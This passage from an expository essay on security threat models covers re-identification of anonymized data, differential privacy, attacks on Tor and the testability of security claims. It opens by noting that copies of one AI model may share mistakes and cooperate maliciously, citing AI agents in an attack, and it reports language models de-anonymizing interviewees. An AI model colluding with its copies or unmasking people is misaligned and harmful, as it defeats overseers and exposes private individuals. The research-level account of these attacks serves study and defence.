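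Ron and colleagues recommend voting anyway, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those contained at least two of the 27 programs that never failed individually, so their majority was always correct. The 5,452 groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but had little effect on the mistake that programs shared.

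Each model wrote only one program per language, so the experiment didn't test repeated attempts by the same model in the same language. Identical copies of one model probably share even more mistakes than different models do. They may also cooperate, as hundreds of AI agents did in an attack in July 2026. A designer who runs ten copies of one model therefore can't safely assume that at most three will become malicious.

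## What if the attacker already knows something about the people in the data?

An attacker can read a published dataset without breaking a cipher or corrupting a computer, so if the data describe patients, their only protection is that he can't tell whose record is whose. Sweeney's *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* describes how organizations usually delete names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers, then assume that the patients are anonymous because the remaining data look anonymous. This protects patients only from an attacker who knows nothing else about them. A real attacker has *auxiliary information*, meaning whatever he knows from other sources, such as a neighbor's age or the day a colleague went into the hospital.

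### A governor and a voter list

In the 1990s the commission that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold a copy to industry. The records had no names, but they listed birth date, sex and ZIP code beside diagnoses and medications. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, recounts buying the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived, for $20. The list gave the same three facts along with each voter's name. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code, so she could match his name to a medical record.

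Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, and could not explain the difference because he lacked details of her method. The census tables he used give ages but not birthdays, so he assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the chance that none of the others has a particular person's birthday is

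(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

Someone who is unique in the population may still be missing from the attacker's list. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) reports that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so the patient could have been an unregistered man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. From the 2000 census count of 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimates that chance at 58%. It gives a higher chance, 77%, that Sweeney had the right record, because a match can be correct even if two men fit.

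These figures include every man of Weld's age as a possible match, but the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of adults in the city were unregistered. If that rate held for the other 173 men, about 61 possible matches remain. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)⁶¹, or about 85%.

Barth-Jones thinks the voter list was unnecessary. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and his discharge the next day. Anyone who had read the coverage could have found his record. This is a good objection to the claim that voter lists expose everybody, but it doesn't help a data publisher much, because newspaper reports are auxiliary information too.

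Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and she named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called her work important but argued that it did not discredit de-identification in general. Golle's figures partly support that view. If a publisher replaces the full birth date with the year, the share of Americans who are unique falls from 63% to 0.2%.

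### Hiding each patient in a group

Sweeney's remedy was to blur the data until each record could belong to several people. The publisher first identifies the *quasi-identifier*, the set of facts an outsider could use to link a record to a name. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of those facts that appears in it appears in at least k records. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give an example with k = 4 and 12 invented patients, shortened here to one row per group:

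| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130** | Under 30 | Heart disease, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 1485* | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| 130** | 30–39 | Cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer |

Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbor Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. He must be in the last group. She can't tell which of the four records is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob does too.

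Such groups turn up by chance. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and the sensitive column takes three equally common values. The chance that all five people in a group share a value is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, so about 148 of the 12,000 groups expose their members' value, affecting about 740 people. Sweeney's example, with k = 2, has the same problem, since in two of its five groups everyone has the same diagnosis.

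Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed that each group should also contain a good mix of sensitive values, a property they call *ℓ-diversity*. This stops Alice from learning Bob's condition from the table alone, but she can still use background knowledge to rule out some conditions. If she knows that a friend in the middle group has neither cancer nor heart disease, she can conclude he has a viral infection.

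k-anonymity also requires the publisher to know what outsiders know. Sweeney states this as an assumption, that the data holder can identify every attribute that may also appear elsewhere, and concedes that the holder can't always know what each recipient knows. She suggests covering the remaining risk with policies and contracts.

### Eight movie ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which movies its customers would like. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about one-eighth of its customers, removing their names but including the date of each rating. Netflix claimed on its website that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in the data, because it had published only a small sample and had altered it.

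Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this case with an explicit adversary model in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*. The attacker wants one person's full record and knows a few of that person's movie ratings, some of which may be wrong. Any rating can help identify the person, so the publisher has no fixed set of quasi-identifiers to obscure.

The attacker compares what he knows with every record in the dataset. For each movie he knows about, a record earns

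w · (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

where r is the difference in stars, d is the difference in days, and w is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated the movie. The weight makes obscure movies count for more. If 100 people rated a film, w = 1/ln 100 = 0.22, and if 100,000 did, w = 0.09. A record that is one star and 14 days off on the obscure film earns 0.22 × (0.51 + 0.63) = 0.25. An exact match on the popular film earns only 0.09 × 2 = 0.18.

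The attacker adds up each record's points and accepts the highest-scoring record only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise he concludes that his target isn't in the sample. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the search again, and the search usually, and correctly, found no match.

| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
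|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings outside the 500 most-rated movies, two possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

The method works because tastes vary so much that most subscribers had nobody in the dataset with even a roughly similar list of movies. Netflix could have defeated the attack by altering the ratings heavily, but that would have ruined the data for the contest. It seems to have altered very little. When Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the data, only 1 of 306 ratings differed for the first and 5 of 229 for the second.

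The percentages come from simulations that drew the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself, so they measure how much he needs to know, not how easily he could learn it. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared a few dozen public profiles on the Internet Movie Database with the Netflix records. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. Nobody confirmed the matches, and two are too few to estimate how many subscribers were exposed, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the two people had publicly rated only some movies, and his Netflix record also revealed strong opinions on political and religious films. Netflix dropped plans for a second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

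### Four places or 15 facts

Location records are just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone data on 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an hour and the area around an antenna, single out 95% of them. The percentage depends on the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen. Larger datasets offer limited protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% on the risk, while a United Nations data center accepts 5%. In each case the attacker still has to learn where the target was at those times.

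Rocher and colleagues addressed the objection that an incomplete dataset gives people plausible deniability, because a record that matches someone might belong to another person with the same traits. They built a statistical model that uses a sample to estimate how common each combination of facts is in the whole population. After they trained it on 1% of a US population, about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. They estimate that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, based on a model of Massachusetts.

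This is a strong answer to the argument from sampling, but it assumes an attacker who knows all 15 facts correctly. Barth-Jones's complaint applies here too, since people move, records contain mistakes, and some people appear in no register. The 99.98% is therefore an upper estimate of what a well-informed attacker could do, and doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed.

### No useful release is safe against every attacker

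In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed, roughly, that official statistics should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without them. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful release can meet this goal.

In her example, the attacker knows that Terry Gross, a radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He can't work out Gross's height from this until someone publishes the average. If the average is 66 inches, he learns that she is 64 inches tall.

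The general proof, which Dwork credits to joint work with Moni Naor, uses the same idea. Suppose the attacker holds a secret about someone, encrypted with a key that can be computed from the survey's results. He can't read it before publication, because the results of a useful survey can't be predicted. Once they are published, he can compute the key and decrypt the secret. So for every useful release, there is some auxiliary information that, combined with it, reveals a secret about someone.

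The encrypted secret is contrived, so a publisher could reasonably plan only for knowledge that attackers are likely to have. The publisher would then have to guess what that knowledge is, and Netflix guessed wrong. Dwork drew a different lesson from the Terry Gross example. The survey's average would reveal her height whether or not she took part, so a publisher can't prevent that by protecting her record. The publisher can promise that taking part will make almost no difference to what an attacker can learn.

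### A coin toss before answering

*Differential privacy*, which Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, makes that promise exact. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and let M be a procedure that publishes results with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, any result is almost as likely with one person's true data as with false data in its place. This holds whatever the attacker already knows, because the definition doesn't depend on his knowledge.

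The oldest example is *randomized response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. In a common version, each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, the person tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for "no" responses, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

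Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, and 200 of them would truthfully say "yes". If the surveyor publishes the exact total, an attacker who knows that 199 of the other 999 are "yes" learns the last person's answer. With randomized response, knowing everyone else's answers doesn't help him, because the last person's coin is independent of theirs. If he thought there was a 10% chance that she was a "yes", her reported "yes" raises it to 25%, and no answer can multiply the odds by more than 3.

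This protection makes the estimate less accurate. The surveyor expects 250 + 200/2 = 350 people to say "yes", and can work backward to estimate that the true answer is "yes" for 20% of respondents. But the typical error is about 3 percentage points, against 1.3 for honest answers, so the surveyor would need almost six times as many people for the same precision. If the surveyor instead collected true answers and added noise only to the total, with the same ε, the total would typically be off by one or two people instead of about 30. However, everyone would have to trust the surveyor with their true answers.

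The guarantee still assumes that the attacker can't see the coins, and it weakens with each new release. If someone answers the same question ten times with fresh coins, the limit of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part.

### The 2020 census

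The US Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential, yet it publishes billions of statistics about small areas. In 2010 it protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between neighborhoods. Its researchers later treated the published tables as a set of equations and solved them to reconstruct a record of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They reported that 46% of these reconstructed records exactly matched real ones. They then linked the records to commercial databases that supplied names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy.

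Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared its 46% match rate with the rate from guessing. A large block probably contains a 34-year-old woman whatever the tables show. When they filled blocks with made-up people of random age and sex and gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% of these people matched a real person. They concluded that the experiment had not shown a credible threat.

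In 2023 John Abowd and colleagues, who had worked on the Bureau's experiment, published a more demanding test. They reported that an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbors. Always guessing the majority would give the wrong answer for all of them. This answers most of Ruggles and Van Riper's objection, though outsiders can't check the 95% figure because only the Bureau has the true answers.

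The Census Bureau kept state population totals exact but added noise to the counts for smaller areas, which states use to draw voting districts. Christopher Kenny and colleagues studied test files released before the final version and found that the noise made it harder to draw districts of equal population. The noise also distorted counts according to how racially and politically mixed a precinct was. Alabama sued to stop the method, but in June 2021 a panel of judges declined to intervene.

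That month the Bureau chose an ε of 17.14 for its data on people in the redistricting files, which meant less noise than in earlier tests. It used a slightly relaxed version of the definition. The corresponding factor, e^17.14, is about 28 million, compared with 3 for the coin. This is a worst-case limit, and Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system did stop their reconstruction attack. But with an ε that large, the evidence that the system protects people comes mainly from tests against particular attacks, and much less from the guarantee that covers every attacker.

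### Language models as investigators

Narayanan and Shmatikov needed data arranged in columns. An investigator trying to identify the writer of an anonymous post had to read it and follow up the clues by hand. Language models can now do much of that work. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. The following month Tianshi Li reported that widely available models with web search had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published research, and in some cases to one person.

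In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported attempts to match accounts across websites, or to match two halves of one person's posting history. In the best case, a system built on language models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. To check the matches, they sometimes had to use people who had publicly linked their own accounts. People who work hard to stay anonymous may be harder to identify, although the models will probably keep improving.

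The same ability can help a publisher. In work presented in 2025, Robin Staab and colleagues had one model guess personal facts from a text and another rewrite the text until the guesses failed. The rewritten text is safer against the guessing model, but someone may later attack it with a better model or with facts the first model lacked. Differential privacy avoids this problem for statistics, but it is much harder to apply to an interview, because noise heavy enough to hide the speaker may also remove most of what made the interview worth publishing.

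## Can a designer leave out an attacker on purpose?

Differential privacy holds no matter what the attacker knows. The designers of Tor, a free network that hides who is visiting which website, instead named an attacker they would not try to stop. People have argued about that decision since 2004.

### Three relays

Tor runs on *relays*, servers that volunteers operate around the world. When Alice opens a website, the Tor software on her computer picks three relays and agrees on a separate key with each. It encrypts her request three times, and each relay removes one layer. The operator of the first relay can see Alice's Internet address and the address of the second relay. The operator of the second can see only the addresses of the first and third. The operator of the third, the exit relay, can see which website she is visiting but not her address. An attacker who runs one of the three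 can't connect Alice with the site, but one who runs the first and the third can.

*Tor*, the 2004 design paper by Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, describes an attacker who can watch some of the network's traffic. The attacker can also create, alter, delete or delay traffic, run his own relays, and take over some of other people's. The paper excludes the *global passive adversary*, who watches all the traffic but doesn't interfere with it. Researchers usually assumed this attacker in theoretical work on anonymity, so Tor's designers were openly accepting a lower standard.

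Dingledine and colleagues also exclude *traffic confirmation*, an attack in which someone who already suspects that Alice is talking to Bob watches both of them to check. The attack works because Tor forwards data almost immediately. If 40 packets leave Alice's computer, followed by a two-second pause and 12 more, much the same pattern comes out at the other end, and encryption doesn't hide it. The designers set out to prevent only *traffic analysis*, in which the attacker uses such patterns to learn where in the network he should attack.

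To hide the pattern, relays would have to hold data back, shuffle it with other people's, or send dummy traffic. Earlier versions of the design had called for all of this, but experience suggested that it used too many resources, and research had shown that even constant dummy traffic between relays left users vulnerable. Delay would also drive people away, which Dingledine and colleagues treat as a security problem because "a system with fewer users provides less anonymity". When a website gets a visit through Tor, the attacker has 100,000 suspects if 100,000 people are connected, but only ten if ten are. Tor was already slow, typically taking 2.8 seconds to load the front page of CNN, compared with about 0.3 seconds for a direct connection.

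### Seeing both ends

Suppose an attacker runs relays with 10% of the network's entry capacity and 5% of its exit capacity. Tor picks relays roughly in proportion to capacity, so he holds both ends of about

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

of connections. (The 2004 paper gives the simpler formula (m/N)² for an attacker with m of N equal relays.)

A 0.5% chance per connection matters because Alice makes many connections. If her software picked new relays each time, the attacker would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing both ends of at least one of 1,000 connections. Tor therefore has each user keep the same few entry relays, called *guards*, for weeks or months. If Alice has one guard, there is a 90% chance that it isn't the attacker's, and he can't see both ends of any of her connections until she changes it. If it is his, he sees both ends of 5% of her connections. Averaged over all users, he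 still sees both ends of 0.5% of connections, but those connections all belong to a tenth of the users.

The benefit shrinks each time the guards change. In 2013 Tor users had three guards and replaced each after 30 to 60 days, so they used about 12 guards in six months. If each guard has a 10% chance of belonging to the attacker, the chance that at least one of the 12 does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. With a single guard replaced at the same rate, the chance would be 34%.

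### How exposed were real users?

Murdoch and Danezis (2005), in *Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor*, set aside the dispute over whether Tor's assumed attacker was realistic and attacked the network using only that attacker's stated powers. Their attacker runs one computer on the Tor network and a website that Alice visits. The website sends her data in bursts of 10 to 25 seconds, separated by pauses, while the computer sends small test messages through each relay in turn and times them. A relay carrying Alice's bursts handles the test messages more slowly, so the delays rise and fall with the bursts.

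Murdoch and Danezis tested 13 of the roughly 50 Tor relays then running. For 11 of them, the match was stronger when the victim's traffic passed through the relay than when it didn't. Guessing would get 11 or more right only about 1% of the time, so the result was unlikely to be chance. A real attacker would have a harder task, because he would have to pick three relays out of 50 without a second run to compare. After finding them, he would still need to see who was connecting to the first one. Murdoch and Danezis expected heavier traffic to blur the measurements, so the attack probably became harder as Tor grew.

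In *Users Get Routed* (2013), Johnson, Wacek and colleagues asked how long an ordinary Tor user would stay safe. They simulated six months of use from records of the real network, which had about 3,000 relays. Their attacker contributed 100 MiB per second of capacity, about as much as several organizations already did, and put five-sixths of it into a guard and the rest into an exit. They assumed he always recognized the same traffic at both ends.

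The attacker caught more than 80% of simulated users at least once in six months under each of five patterns of use, but he typically saw both ends of only 0.25% to 1.5% of their connections. The first figure matters to a dissident who could go to prison over a single exposed visit, and the second to someone avoiding advertisers. With a tenth of the capacity, the attacker had less than a 10% chance of catching a user at all.

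An attacker may not need relays, because Alice's traffic to her guard and the exit's traffic to the website pass through networks that telephone and Internet companies own. A company whose network lies on both routes can see both ends. Johnson and colleagues placed their simulated users in five large European networks. In the worst location, a single company could have exposed more than 98% of users within three months. In the best location, more than half of the users who did everyday browsing were not exposed during the whole period. Adding a second company more than doubled the number of everyday users exposed within a month. Alice can't easily tell which kind of location she is in.

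*RAPTOR* (2015) showed that these companies could see more than earlier studies had assumed. Traffic often takes one route to a website and a different one back, and a company that sees only one direction at each end can still match the traffic at the two ends. In tests on the live network, this matching was 95% accurate, with no false matches observed. Routes also change over time, which lets more companies see the traffic. *RAPTOR* estimates that separate return routes and changes in routes increase the threat by 50% to 100%. A company can also divert traffic to itself by falsely announcing that it is the best route to a relay.

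In *Counter-RAPTOR*, Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing guards whose networks are harder to divert traffic from, which improved users' security by up to 36% on average. They also built a system that watches for suspicious route announcements, and it caught a real diversion that they carried out themselves. Neither measure helps against a company that is already on both routes.

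Matching also now requires less traffic. *DeepCorr* (2018) trained a neural network on the distortions that Tor adds to traffic. The network matched the two ends of a connection with 96% accuracy, using about 900 packets (roughly 900 kilobytes) per connection. RAPTOR's method reached 4% on the same data, probably because it requires a much longer period of observation.

### How often is a match wrong?

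Accuracy figures like these can mislead, because an attacker who watches many people compares far more wrong pairs than right ones. Suppose he watches 10,000 connections entering Tor and the same 10,000 leaving it. Of the 100 million possible pairs, 10,000 are genuine. If his method finds 96% of the genuine pairs and wrongly accepts only 0.1% of the others, he gets 9,600 correct matches and about 100,000 false ones, so about 9% of his matches are right.

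Even if an experiment finds no false matches in 3,000 comparisons of non-matching pairs, the true false match rate could still be 0.1%, which is enough to produce the 100,000 false matches.

The objection applies strongly to mass surveillance but only weakly to an attacker who already has a suspect. If he compares Alice's connection with the same 10,000 leaving Tor, at a false-match rate of 0.001, he can expect ten false matches. If he repeats the comparison when she visits the same site again, and the errors are independent, the expected number of sites that falsely match both times is 10,000 × 0.001², or 0.01. Traffic confirmation, the attack that the 2004 paper left out, is therefore most reliable against people already under investigation.

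### The relays of 2014

On July 4, 2014, Tor's operators found a group of relays that attackers had been using for up to five months to try to identify users. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014; "arma" is Dingledine's user name) reports that the attackers had signed up about 115 relays, with 6.4% of the network's guard capacity. They were apparently targeting people who ran or visited *onion services*, websites that hide their own location and can be reached only through Tor.

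To find an onion service, Alice's software asks a relay that acts as a directory. If the attackers ran that relay, it sent the service's name back toward Alice, encoded as a sequence of two kinds of command. If they also ran her guard, it decoded the name and recorded her address. The attackers could learn which services she had looked up, though probably not which pages she read. Any other relay in the guard position could also have decoded the signal.

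The attacker only ran some relays and altered some traffic, abilities well within Tor's threat model, but he used them for a form of traffic confirmation, which the model excludes. Tor's operators noticed the new relays in January and decided that the group wasn't large enough to worry about. They later closed the hole he had used and began moving users from three guards to one, but arma warns that passively matching traffic by timing and volume would probably have worked just as well, and that nobody knew how to prevent it.

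arma suspected the researchers behind a canceled conference talk on identifying Tor users. In 2016 a US federal judge confirmed that a Carnegie Mellon University institute had identified users in research paid for by the Defense Department, and that investigators had obtained the results by subpoena.

The 2004 paper also overstated Tor's protection against an attack it did cover, *tagging*, in which a hostile first relay alters the data and a hostile exit looks for the alteration. Dingledine and colleagues thought that integrity checks prevented this. But Tor encrypts by XORing data with a stream of numbers, so if the first relay XORs a byte with 5, the exit can XOR it with 5 again and restore the original before the check. In November 2025 the Tor Project announced a new encryption method, Counter Galois Onion, which makes any alteration scramble the data beyond repair but does not prevent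 timing attacks.

### A court order in Frankfurt

In September 2024, German journalists reported that police had identified Tor users between 2019 and 2021. Cyber Daily's *German law enforcement successfully de-anonymises Tor network, report claims* says the main target was an administrator of Boystown, a forum for child sexual abuse material, whom police arrested in 2021. He used Ricochet, a chat program that ran as an onion service on his own computer. Police worked out which guard relay he was using. A Frankfurt court then ordered the telephone company Telefónica to identify the o2 customers connecting to that relay. marx.wtf's *Law enforcement undermines Tor*, whose writer reviewed documents from the investigation, reports four successful identifications.

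*Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), the Tor Project's reply, concerns one Ricochet user and says the Project wasn't shown the documents. It suggests a *guard discovery* attack, in which the attacker runs ordinary middle relays and keeps contacting the onion service, which builds a new path each time. He sends a recognizable pattern down each path until one of his own relays detects it from the position next to the guard. With 5% of the middle relay capacity, he has a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. Newer versions of Tor reuse a small set of relays in that position, so repeated attempts gain him little.

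isabela and pavel stress that the user had an old version of a long-retired program without this protection. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because Ricochet's successor got the protection only in June 2022, after the attacks. An optional add-on existed earlier, which the user also lacked. A reader on the Tor Project's forum raised a better objection. German authorities can watch so much of the country's traffic that they may not have needed any relays, and reusing middle relays wouldn't stop someone who simply watches the connections. The public evidence doesn't show which method they used.

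Ordinary browsing appears to have been safer. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, saw the documents and told DW there was no evidence of a risk to people who only use the Tor browser. A chat program that stays online for months and answers strangers gives an attacker far more chances than a browser that loads a few pages and disconnects.

### Paying for the stronger attacker with delay

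The threat models of some anonymity systems do include an attacker who watches the whole network. David Chaum proposed the first such system in 1981. In his *mixnet*, each relay, or *mix*, collects messages, removes a layer of encryption from each, and sends them on in a different order. If a mix waits for 100 messages, an observer sees 100 go in and 100 come out but cannot match them by timing.

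How long a message waits in a mix depends on how busy the system is. If the mix holds messages until it has 100, a message waits at most a minute when 100 arrive every minute, but it can wait ten hours when only ten arrive every hour. Dingledine and colleagues, two of whom had helped design the e-mail mixnet Mixminion, concede that such systems resist strong global attackers but say they are too slow for browsing or chat.

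Mixing doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose Alice writes to Bob every day through a mix that handles 100 messages at a time, and the other 99 go to random people out of 1,000. Each of those 1,000 people has about a 9% chance of receiving a message from a given batch. After five days, we would expect fewer than 0.01 people other than Bob to have received a message from all five of Alice's batches, so Bob stands out. Murdoch and Danezis cite work showing that repeated communication would eventually expose people even if the mixing were perfect. To hide a regular habit, Alice would have to send dummy messages on days when she has nothing to say, and Bob would have to receive them.

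Newer mixnets keep the wait bearable by combining short random delays with a steady stream of dummy messages. NymVPN, launched commercially in 2025, offers this and a faster mode that skips the mixing. Its customers can therefore choose between speed and stronger protection against an attacker who watches the whole network. Tor's designers chose speed for all their users in 2004.

### Was the exclusion worth it?

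Tor's growth supports the designers' bet. In May 2004 it had 32 relays and at most several hundred users, while the network of anonymous e-mail mixes had about 40 relays. By 2013 Tor had roughly 3,000 relays and hundreds of thousands of daily users. A system that took minutes to load a page could hardly have become so popular, though Tor's growth doesn't prove that delays would have kept people away. With few users, such a system would have given each of them few others to hide among.

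Stating the exclusion openly also made the research more precise. Murdoch and Danezis could show that their attack needed no capability the designers had ruled out, and Johnson and colleagues could measure a weakness the designers had admitted. However, calling an attack "outside the threat model" can end a discussion that should continue, particularly when the excluded attacker sounds exotic. An attacker can identify Alice by watching only the two ends of her connection, although "global passive adversary" suggests an intelligence agency that taps every cable. The German police, far from the most capable attackers, needed one relay's address and one telephone company's records. The design paper's list of non-goals is more useful here because it describes Tor as "not secure against end-to-end attacks", whoever carries them out.

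Users are unlikely to read that list. isabela and pavel told them they could keep using Tor Browser "securely and anonymously" and mentioned that long connections are easier to trace. They didn't mention that Tor's design leaves out attackers who can watch both ends of a connection. One reader then asked whether to switch the browser to offline mode before going to lunch. That was a sensible question, and the 2004 threat model doesn't answer it, though a single question can't show how common such confusion is. Johnson and colleagues come closer to an answer, because they estimate how long a given pattern of use stays safe against a given attacker. *Trust-based Anonymous Communication* (2011), by Johnson, Syverson, Dingledine and Mathewson, goes further by modeling users who trust different parts of the network to different degrees. That suits the problem better than excluding the same attacker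 for everybody, because a company's network may threaten one user and be harmless to another.

I think the designers were right to leave the attacker out, and wrong only if they expected such attackers to stay rare. The police and the telephone company are the usual attackers for a source who wants to send a newspaper documents about a government. According to marx.wtf, submission sites for whistleblowers usually have little traffic until somebody sends something, so a source has few other users to hide among. The site's author now questions whether to keep recommending onion services to journalists and whistleblowers.

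## Does naming the attacker make a security claim testable?

Tor's designers stated which attackers they would not try to stop, so Murdoch and Danezis could test whether Tor withstood the others. Most everyday security advice, such as telling users to put a symbol in their password or change it every few months, names no attacker. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation could prove such advice wrong.

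### Why advice only accumulates

A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because somebody might still break in. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online store for 15 years without incident. A critic can still insist that someone will eventually guess it, and another year without incident wouldn't prove the critic wrong.

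Claims that a measure is *necessary* are the hardest to refute. Refuting "a password must contain a symbol to be secure" would require a secure password without a symbol, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Claims that a measure is *sufficient* are easier to refute. If random 40-character passwords are supposed to be safe from guessing, one successful guess disproves it. But people easily go from saying a measure is enough to saying it is required, and no evidence can then correct them.

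A new attack can therefore add a rule to the list, but nothing can remove one, and the list may grow until nobody can follow it. For example, using a different password for every account stops a thief who steals one password from using it elsewhere. Herley cites a calculation for someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of 40 bits each, as hard to guess as 40 coin tosses. The passwords take 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits to remember, and matching them to the right accounts takes about 525 more. The total is equivalent to memorizing 1,362 digits of π. Users also can't easily tell which rules to skip. In one survey, 231 security experts differed greatly on which advice mattered most.

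Even the modest claim that symbols in passwords "improve" security is hard to test. If people who use symbols suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, a defender of requiring them can say that symbols are a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that never sank. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is false. The conditions must be precise enough to check, which rules out conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", whose presence nobody could establish.

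### An attacker with a guessing budget

A year later Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, gave an example of a precise condition. Their attacker can steal a server's file of hashed (scrambled) passwords but can make no more than 10¹⁴ guesses. There are 62⁸, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, passwords of eight random letters and digits, so the attacker has a 46% chance of guessing a given one. With ten characters, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,400.

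Against this attacker, the claim that a password needs a symbol is false, since ten random letters and digits do well without one. Even a claim that a measure is necessary can be refuted once the attacker is named. The assumption that this attacker will appear is now the untestable part. A successful attack will reveal that the designer underestimated the number of guesses he can make, but if nobody ever steals the file, users won't find out that they memorized longer passwords unnecessarily.

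Herley and van Oorschot apply the same reasoning to mathematical proofs. A proof can't guarantee that a real system will resist attack, as the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi showed, but they value it because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". For example, Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a key over a public line, depends on a few well-understood assumptions, so after reports that the NSA had compromised it, researchers could work out where the weakness might lie.

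A testable claim may still go untested. In 1978 Morris and Thompson recommended using digits and symbols in passwords, assuming that this would lead users to choose random-looking ones. Few people seem to have tested that assumption for three decades, and researchers who eventually did found it was wrong.

### Pictures with a limit on the changes

Machine learning is the best place to see what happens to claims about a stated attacker, because researchers there have repeatedly attacked each other's defenses. Many of these defenses concern *adversarial examples*, inputs that somebody has designed to make a system err. An attacker might change a photo of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program labels it a dog. Researchers usually require the altered picture x′ to stay close to the original x:

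D(x, x′) ≤ ε

D measures the distance between the pictures, and ε is the largest distance allowed. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is often 8 steps on a scale of 256, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

Even so, nobody can check every permitted change. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 17 choices for most of them, the number of possible alterations has thousands of digits. Random testing doesn't help much, because if a system fails on one alteration in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Researchers therefore have to search for the worst alteration, and if they don't find a failure, they may just have searched badly.

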